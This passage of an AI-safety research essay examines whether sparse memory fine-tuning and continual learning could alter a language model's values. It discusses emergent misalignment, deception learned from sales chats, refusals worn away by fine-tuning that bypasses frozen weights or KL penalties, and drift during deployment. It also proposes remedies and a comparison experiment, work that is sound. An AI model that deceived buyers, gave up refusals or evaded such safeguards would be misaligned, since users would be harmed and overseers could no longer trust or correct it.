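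Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, searched for changes without deciding in advance what to measure. Their program gives the original and altered models the same prompts, and a language model proposes a difference between the two sets of replies. A second model then uses that description to try to tell the two models' replies apart on new prompts, without being told which model wrote which. On prompts covering 135 traits and opinions, an average of 41 proposed differences were confirmed after knowledge editing, compared with 108 after training a model to imitate another's reasoning. The differences after editing were weak. The second model ranked a pair of replies correctly about 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and only 57 percent on prompts about other traits.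 On a set of prompts about social groups, however, editing produced more confirmed differences than the reasoning training, a much larger intervention (37 of 50 against 25).

These figures show that fact edits can change how a model writes about subjects unrelated to the edited facts. They don't show that the changes concern ethics, since many could be changes in tone or detail. Pope and colleagues note that reducing each reply to a yes or no can miss differences in how the model justifies or qualifies its answer.

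*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) used edits to directly steer the moral behaviour of AI agents towards benefit or harm. The edits barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, including NaturalQuestions and GSM8K, so a model could pass the usual tests for forgetting even after an update changed its moral behaviour. But these edits were designed to change behaviour, so they don't show that learning ordinary facts would change it too.

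Small effects from fact edits may also be misleading because many edits are shallow. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that two common editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, redirect the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old fact, which remains stored. Slocum and colleagues compared several ways of implanting 24 false facts in a model with 70 billion parameters. To test the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature. After synthetic document fine-tuning, the model used the false temperature in such estimates. Direct edits to the weights mostly failed this test. A fact that the model doesn't use in its reasoning is unlikely to affect its values.

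Sparse memory fine-tuning resembles both methods. Like an edit, it changes a few places in the model. But Lin and colleagues trained on many paraphrases of a fact or variants of a paragraph, which resembles training on synthetic documents. They tested whether the model could answer questions, not whether it drew further conclusions from what it had learned. If sparse updates create shallow knowledge, they should affect values less, but they would also be less useful.

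### Which effects could pass through rarely read slots

If the model reads the updated slots only in contexts similar to the training text, learning a fact should affect its behavior only in those contexts.

A fact that changes which action serves an existing goal would easily affect the model's behavior. For example, the model reads the slots storing a kettle's product recall when someone asks about that kettle, which is when the fact should matter. A more distant conclusion, such as one about the bakery's budget, requires the model to retrieve the baking temperature. If it writes out its reasoning, the words about ovens and temperatures could cause it to read the right slots.

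Sparse memory fine-tuning would only partly stop facts about the model itself from changing its behavior elsewhere. If documents describe Claude by name, some of the changed slots may respond to that name, and developers often include a model's name in the instructions that precede every conversation. Attention could then carry the change into all replies. Slots that respond only to discussions of consciousness would affect a question about being shut down more than a recipe. The misalignment in the Hitler experiment would have to spread further, to questions unrelated to music or childhood. Slots used at the start of every reply could spread it that far, if the rule selected them.

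A way of acting is the hardest thing to spread to new situations through sparse memory updates. A model that has read articles about reward hacking must apply the lesson while writing a product review or a Python function, whose wording is very different from the articles'. Slots that respond only to the articles would not be read there. Whether this protects the model's values depends on what the queries represent. Lin and colleagues' memory layer sits in the middle of the network, where a token's vector may already encode the kind of situation as well as the words. A slot that responds to chances for an AI to cheat would rarely be read in web text but would be read in the situations that reveal a model's values. Conditional memory, by contrast, could carry a way of acting to new subjects only through phrases that they share with the training text.

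Zhao and Wu (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. In their account, training that changes the default persona spreads widely, while training that changes a local persona tends to affect only its own context. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours in 15 contexts, and found that earlier training in the default context can make later training in other contexts spread further. If this holds for memory layers, the effect of an update would depend on earlier updates as well as on the slots it changes.

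Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how often a trained behaviour appears in its own domain and how often it appears elsewhere:

z(elsewhere) ≈ a + b × z(own domain)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. Much the same line fitted Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or stopping training early mostly moved a model along the line, so when the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less well. Changing which layers to train could alter the slope b. For example, if a is −1 and the behaviour appears in 84 percent of replies in its own domain, it would appear in 50 percent of replies elsewhere with a slope of 1, and in 31 percent with a slope of 0.5.

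For unsafe behaviour, Mukherjee and colleagues found a shallower slope when they trained only the later layers, with strong learning but less spread. This gives some support to the idea that limiting where an update acts can limit how far its effects spread. But they trained ordinary weights, and a single memory layer in the middle of the network is not a late layer, so their result doesn't show whether training that layer would give a shallower or steeper slope.

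### Why most facts are probably harmless

Many of the striking results come from data that researchers built to produce them, such as 90 facts chosen to fit Hitler. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect after about 59 million tokens of text that repeated the same few claims. That is roughly 14 times as much text as Lin and colleagues used in their whole run of 1,000 trivia facts. Hu and colleagues point out that their setup made the claims artificially prominent and that the results don't indicate an immediate safety concern. Unrelated facts have no common message that could build up this way.

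The effects also tend to weaken on topics further from the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted answers to political questions more than answers about broader worldviews, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias. *what happens when you train models on false facts* found that training changed unrelated beliefs along with the intended ones in a 3-billion-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same. The models in the sparse memory experiments were smaller still, so they may be more prone to these unrelated changes than the larger models that companies deploy. Both results concern beliefs and opinions, which are easier to shift than conduct.

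An ordinary factual update most likely has no effect on a model's values, but the evidence for this is thin. Most studies that teach models facts never test values, and those that do often use multiple-choice questions. The cases where values do change matter most for updates about AI. Tice and colleagues used a filter to remove text about AI and negative text about intelligent non-human characters, and it flagged 9.3 percent of their web data. A model that kept learning from the news would regularly read about the conduct of AI systems, including its own. Those articles would be factual, and many would give a similar picture of how AI systems behave.

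## Could slots be chosen so as to protect a model's values?

When the background corpus is random web text, the slot-selection rule protects the slots that web text uses all the time, such as those for syntax. Web text rarely contains situations that reveal a model's values, such as an adviser who would earn more by lying. If a memory layer has slots that respond to such situations, they would appear unused, and the rule could select them for updating. This argument is based on the formula, and nobody has looked for such slots.

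### What the rule leaves open

Suppose the background corpus has 1,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, about 4 million tokens in all. Three slots might then compare as follows:

| Slot | Web tokens that read it | Background batches that read it | Logarithm in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average slot | 1 in 8,000 | about 390 | 0.93 |
| Chances to deceive a buyer | 1 in 10 million | probably none | 6.91 |

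A slot that the model never reads while processing the new text scores zero, however high its logarithm, so it is not selected. Teaching the model how long a swimmer's ban lasted would not change the third slot.

The rule stops protecting the third slot when the new material contains similar situations. A shop might train its model on old sales chats in which the sellers often knew about a fault that the buyer had not asked about. The model would read the third slot when processing those chats, so the rule would rank it near the top, and training would store there whatever the sellers usually did. The rule therefore gives less protection the more the new material has to do with conduct.

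The argument is limited because a model may answer honestly using slots that it also reads for ordinary explanations, and web text would protect those slots. Much of what makes a model honest may also be in the rest of the network, which sparse memory fine-tuning freezes.

### Adding conduct to the background corpus

An obvious remedy is to add text in which values show, such as refusals, moral dilemmas and transcripts of agent tasks that offer a chance to cheat. How much this "conduct corpus" helps depends on its share of the background. Suppose the sales chats read the deception slot 640 times per batch, ten times in each of 64 chats, and read a slot for one product's name 200 times. Nine in ten conduct batches read the deception slot, while no background batch of either kind reads the product slot. With 524,288 reads per batch, the scores are:

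| Background corpus | Batches that read the deception slot | Its score | Score of the product slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 web batches | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0026 |
| 900 web, 100 conduct | 90 | 0.0029 | 0.0026 |
| 500 web, 500 conduct | 450 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |

If the conduct corpus makes up a tenth of the background, the deception slot still ranks above the slot for the product's name. If it makes up half, the deception slot ranks well below the name slot, but slots that only web text uses lose protection. For a slot that 40 percent of web batches and no conduct batches read, the logarithm rises from 0.91 with no conduct text in the background to 1.61 with half.

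A developer could avoid this trade-off by scoring each slot against each corpus separately and keeping its lower score, though nobody has tried this. With 1,000 web batches and 100 conduct batches, the deception slot would score 0.00013 and the product slot 0.0018.

Even then, the rule would protect only what many conduct batches have in common. A slot that just one of the 100 batches reads has a logarithm of 3.9, against 4.6 for a slot that none of them reads, so it gets little protection. Lin and colleagues had the same problem with trivia questions, and dilemmas probably vary as much. The corpus also covers only situations that its developer thought of. It makes some wanted learning harder too, because a shop that trains on customer conversations needs to update some of the slots that the corpus protects.

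### A list of slots that no update may train

A stricter version never trains a fixed list of slots. The list needs a threshold, for example only slots that the model reads many times more often in the conduct corpus than in web text. Without a threshold, it would contain every slot read in the conduct corpus. A thousand conversations of 500 tokens make 64 million reads, or about 61 for every slot in a table of about a million. Unless the reads were very uneven, the list would cover almost the whole table and leave almost no slots to train.

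Another way to shorten the list of slots to freeze is to include only those read in the part of a reply where the protected behaviour is decided. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qi and colleagues traced the fragility of safety training to its concentration in the first few tokens of the output. Over ten tokens, the model reads at most 1,280 slots, about 0.1 percent of the table. Freezing those slots would also address the concern that training might change a slot tied to the marker that opens each reply.

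Freezing a slot keeps its contents exactly the same, but a token that reads it also reads slots that are not frozen, and updates to those slots can still change what the layer adds to the residual stream. Changes to the layer's output at the user's words also reach the start of the reply through attention.

Earlier work on ordinary weights met a similar difficulty. In 2024, Boyi Wei and colleagues located the weights that seemed most critical to a chat model's refusals, about 3 percent of the total. Removing them broke the refusals but did little harm to other abilities. However, freezing them did not stop a small amount of fine-tuning from undoing the refusals, probably because training could still change the other 97 percent in ways that bypassed the frozen weights.

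A map of the critical weights can also go out of date. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured how sensitive a model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity was low after safety training, but fine-tuning on harmless data made it 11.2 times as high in the last layer. The same measure for SciQ, a set of science questions, rose only 1.2-fold. Refusals fell sharply, while accuracy on SciQ fell by only about 10 percent. A developer who used the first measurement to choose which weights to freeze could have missed the layer where the damage appeared.

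Sparse memory fine-tuning avoids part of this problem. The rest of the network is frozen, so training cannot build a detour there, and with a single memory layer the same text always reads the same slots. But training could still build a detour through the unlisted slots. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that learn after release, raises the related concern that a model may stop refusing a request because it has learned to categorise it differently, even though it still treats requests it recognises as harmful the same way. A memory layer in the middle of the network could cause this by changing the representation of the request that the later, frozen blocks receive.

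Developers could also create the protected part on purpose. *Safin-1* (2026) describes a model whose frozen network reads from a bank of memory states. The researchers added one persistent state for safety and trained only that state, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 915 harmless requests with helpful replies. They included the harmless requests to keep the model from refusing everything. A memory-layer model could similarly hold its refusals in a few dedicated slots, which would be easy to list. Its other values, such as honesty in a sales chat, would be harder to collect in one place.

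### Penalising changed answers

Instead of restricting which slots may change, a developer can penalise what the changes do. The training program stores the original model's predictions on a set of protected prompts and adds a term to the loss:

loss = loss on new material + β × average KL(original, updated)

The average is over the protected prompts, KL is the measure of difference between distributions described earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

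The best evidence for this approach comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, with a KL penalty for changing their behavior on other subjects. The models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The method worked for steering vectors and for LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, so even an update with very few parameters can stay narrow if the loss penalizes broader changes.

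Their conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, examines why training does not find this narrow solution by itself. They found that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming generally misaligned, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If the same holds for memory slots, a developer can't rely on training to choose the narrow solution just because narrow slots are available. The penalty might also have to stay in place during later updates, or the model could drift back to the general solution.

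In sparse memory fine-tuning, the penalty would act only through the slots the rule selected. If the protected prompts read none of those slots, their answers don't change and the penalty is zero. If they read some, the penalty's gradient opposes the update in only those slots. The penalty requires an extra pass over the protected prompts at each step, which is a form of the replay that Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

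An average can also hide the change that matters. Suppose the original model refuses each protected request 98 percent of the time. If an update lowers this to 97 percent on every prompt, the average KL is 0.0019. If it changes only one prompt in a thousand, lowering refusal there to 50 percent, the average KL is 0.0006. The second update is more worrying, but its penalty is smaller. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) warns in general terms that a small KL does not imply global safety. Its method compares the old and updated models on prompts held out of training, then accepts or rejects the whole update. Holding the prompts out matters because training can keep the penalty low on the prompts it uses and still change the model's answers to others.

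In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) estimate the safety risk during training, either with a judge or from the model's internal activity before it replies, and adjust the constraint on updates accordingly. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this preserved alignment under both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning, with competitive task performance. They conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that don't adapt. Their work concerns how models handle harmful requests, where problems are easier to detect than a subtle change in whose interests the model favours.

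Any penalty on changed answers also preserves the original model's mistakes. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, defines the objective of continual alignment as a loss on current preferences plus a term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. It also notes that the desired behaviour changes as regulations and norms change. Someone would have to remove a prompt from the protected set whenever the right answer to it changed.

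### Deciding in advance where learning goes

The remedies so far look for value-related slots after the model has learned its values. Gradient routing instead controls where learning takes place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by masks that depend on the data, so that a given kind of text trains only a given part of the network. Their code uses the same detach function as Lin and colleagues' mask, but in gradient routing a person decides which text trains which part, while sparse memory fine-tuning uses read counts.

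In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 303 million weights and let predictions of the word "California" train only the first number of the residual stream in certain layers. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted training on those words. They call this absorption. Because related material tends to collect in the same place, the labels that mark which words to restrict need not be complete.

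In another experiment, which comes closer to values, a small agent learned to reach two kinds of squares on a grid, diamonds and ghosts, with the learning of each behaviour routed to its own module. Removing the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only 1 percent of the training data had labels. Moving to one kind of square is a very simple goal, but the experiment suggests that training can store tendencies, as well as facts, in a chosen part of a network.

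Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, developed the idea into selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and hidden units for a subject and treats text in three ways during pretraining:

1. Text that a classifier labels as the subject trains only the reserved part.
2. Text that it labels as unrelated runs with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to do without it.
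3. Text with no clear label trains everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The researchers tested this on biology knowledge in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of general ability, it removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. General learning took about 6 percent more computation. The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, against 13 million for a model in which researchers had suppressed biology knowledge after training. Among separate models of 8 to 64 million weights, less of the target knowledge leaked out of the reserved part in the larger models.

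A developer could pretrain a memory-layer model in this way, using text about conduct to train a reserved block of slots that later updates never touch. One difficulty is that the experiments with text localised a language and a branch of science, which have their own vocabulary, whereas honesty can matter in a text on any subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to modules that a developer can switch on or off for different users. In its account of that work, Anthropic cautions that some capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and says that it has not applied the method to any Claude model.

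Timing is another difficulty, because masking does not move what a model already knows. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied gradient masking alone to an already trained mixture-of-experts model with added experts. After those experts were removed, the model still scored 68.4 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25 percent. The mask had kept new material out of the original experts, but they still had their earlier knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that locating such knowledge after training is also hard.

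These methods are meant for removing knowledge, which requires all of that knowledge to be inside the reserved part. Protecting values also requires that nothing outside the reserved part override them, and no experiment on masking has tested whether this holds.

### Learning after release

None of these remedies offers a guarantee, so a developer would still have to test the updated model. Testers currently examine a model with fixed weights, and users then get that same model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that continual learning changes this. It gives the example of a coding assistant that updates on what satisfies its users. People who push back on a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even without an attack, and the test report no longer describes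 the model in use.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar case in terms of a "last-mover advantage". Safety training now comes last, after everything that might have damaged the model's values. With continual learning, most later training would come from the model's work, which nobody would have selected with alignment in mind. The essay compares this to people whose jobs in sales make them better at manipulation over time. It considers the risk much more severe when updates are unbounded, meaning the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version testers examined. By this definition, sparse memory fine-tuning is bounded only by the size of its memory table, unless the developer adds a limit.

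*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against freezing a deployed model, because a fixed system degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. Continual learning could also let a model adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. These are fair reasons not to freeze a model for good, but they aren't reasons to skip testing, since periodic, tested updates would also keep a model current.

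Most proposals for managing the problem combine repeated tests with control over what the model learns. The Oxford essay suggests re-evaluating the model when it drifts past a set limit, logging what it learned, and separating stable parts that hold safety behaviour from plastic parts that learn. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will release tested snapshots at intervals. It suggests a small amount of character training, which reinforces the model's intended personality and values, before each redeployment, perhaps daily. In *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose putting fast learning in a separate store outside the model and only rarely transferring it into the weights. They consider sparse updates to the core model still prone to forgetting.

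The slides for *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) describe current evaluation methods as too expensive to run continually, and describe a future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own constantly learning model. Sparse updates could slightly reduce the testing needed. In a model with one memory layer and everything else frozen, a test conversation that reads no changed slot must give exactly the same result as before, so it need not be repeated. But if one 500-token conversation in four reads a slot changed for a single fact, as estimated earlier, about 95 percent would read a changed slot after ten facts, and few tests could be skipped.

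Curating the new material takes fewer resources than testing but is less reliable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety training. Dropping them preserved alignment substantially better across several model families, while performance on the new tasks stayed competitive. But this kind of filter scores examples individually, and the 90 harmless answers that gave a model a Hitler persona did so in combination. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed the researcher Owain Evans about that experiment in 2026, notes that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

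### A test that would compare the methods

A direct experiment on whether sparse updates spare a model's values is feasible with existing techniques. It would teach one chat model with a memory layer the same material by sparse memory fine-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Using the same starting model for every method would avoid the mismatch in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Four sets of training material would separate the possible causes:

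| Material | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Flawed medical advice | Known to cause broad misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning |
| Correct advice on the same questions | Shows the effect of the subject and format alone |
| Trivia facts | Represents an ordinary factual update |
| Accurate reports of how AI systems behave | Tests facts that bear on the model itself |

The replies in the first two sets should be the same length, to rule out the artefact that *An Emergent Mirage* found. The experiment would run the sparse method twice, once with web text as the background and once with a conduct corpus added. It would run LoRA at a low rank, at a high rank, and once more with the background text mixed in as replay.

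A method that learns less will usually also change a model's values less, so the researchers should save each model at many points during training and compare versions that have learned equally well. For the flawed advice, these could be versions that give bad advice in half of their replies to new medical questions. For facts, they could be versions that are equally accurate on reworded questions.

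The test questions should cover the training subject, related subjects such as legal and financial advice, and distant situations such as an agent task where the model could cheat. Some should imitate the format of the training data, since a change that depends on context may not show up in plain questions. For each question, the program should also record how much of the memory layer's output came from changed slots. If the model is protected because the changed slots are rarely read, misaligned answers should become more common as that share rises.

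If a model gives no misaligned answers in 1,000 independent replies, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies. Asking questions that make the model read the changed slots would reveal rare effects in fewer replies than enlarging a random sample.

The comparison is informative only if LoRA or full fine-tuning on the flawed advice makes the model broadly misaligned. If neither does, the model may be too small or too weak to show the effect, and finding no misalignment after sparse memory fine-tuning would mean little. If either does, and sparse memory fine-tuning gives fewer misaligned answers to distant questions for the same amount of learning, then confining the update also helps confine the change in values. But if the improvement appears only on questions for which the model doesn't read the changed slots, the misalignment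 is still there and could appear when a user raises a subject that makes the model read them.
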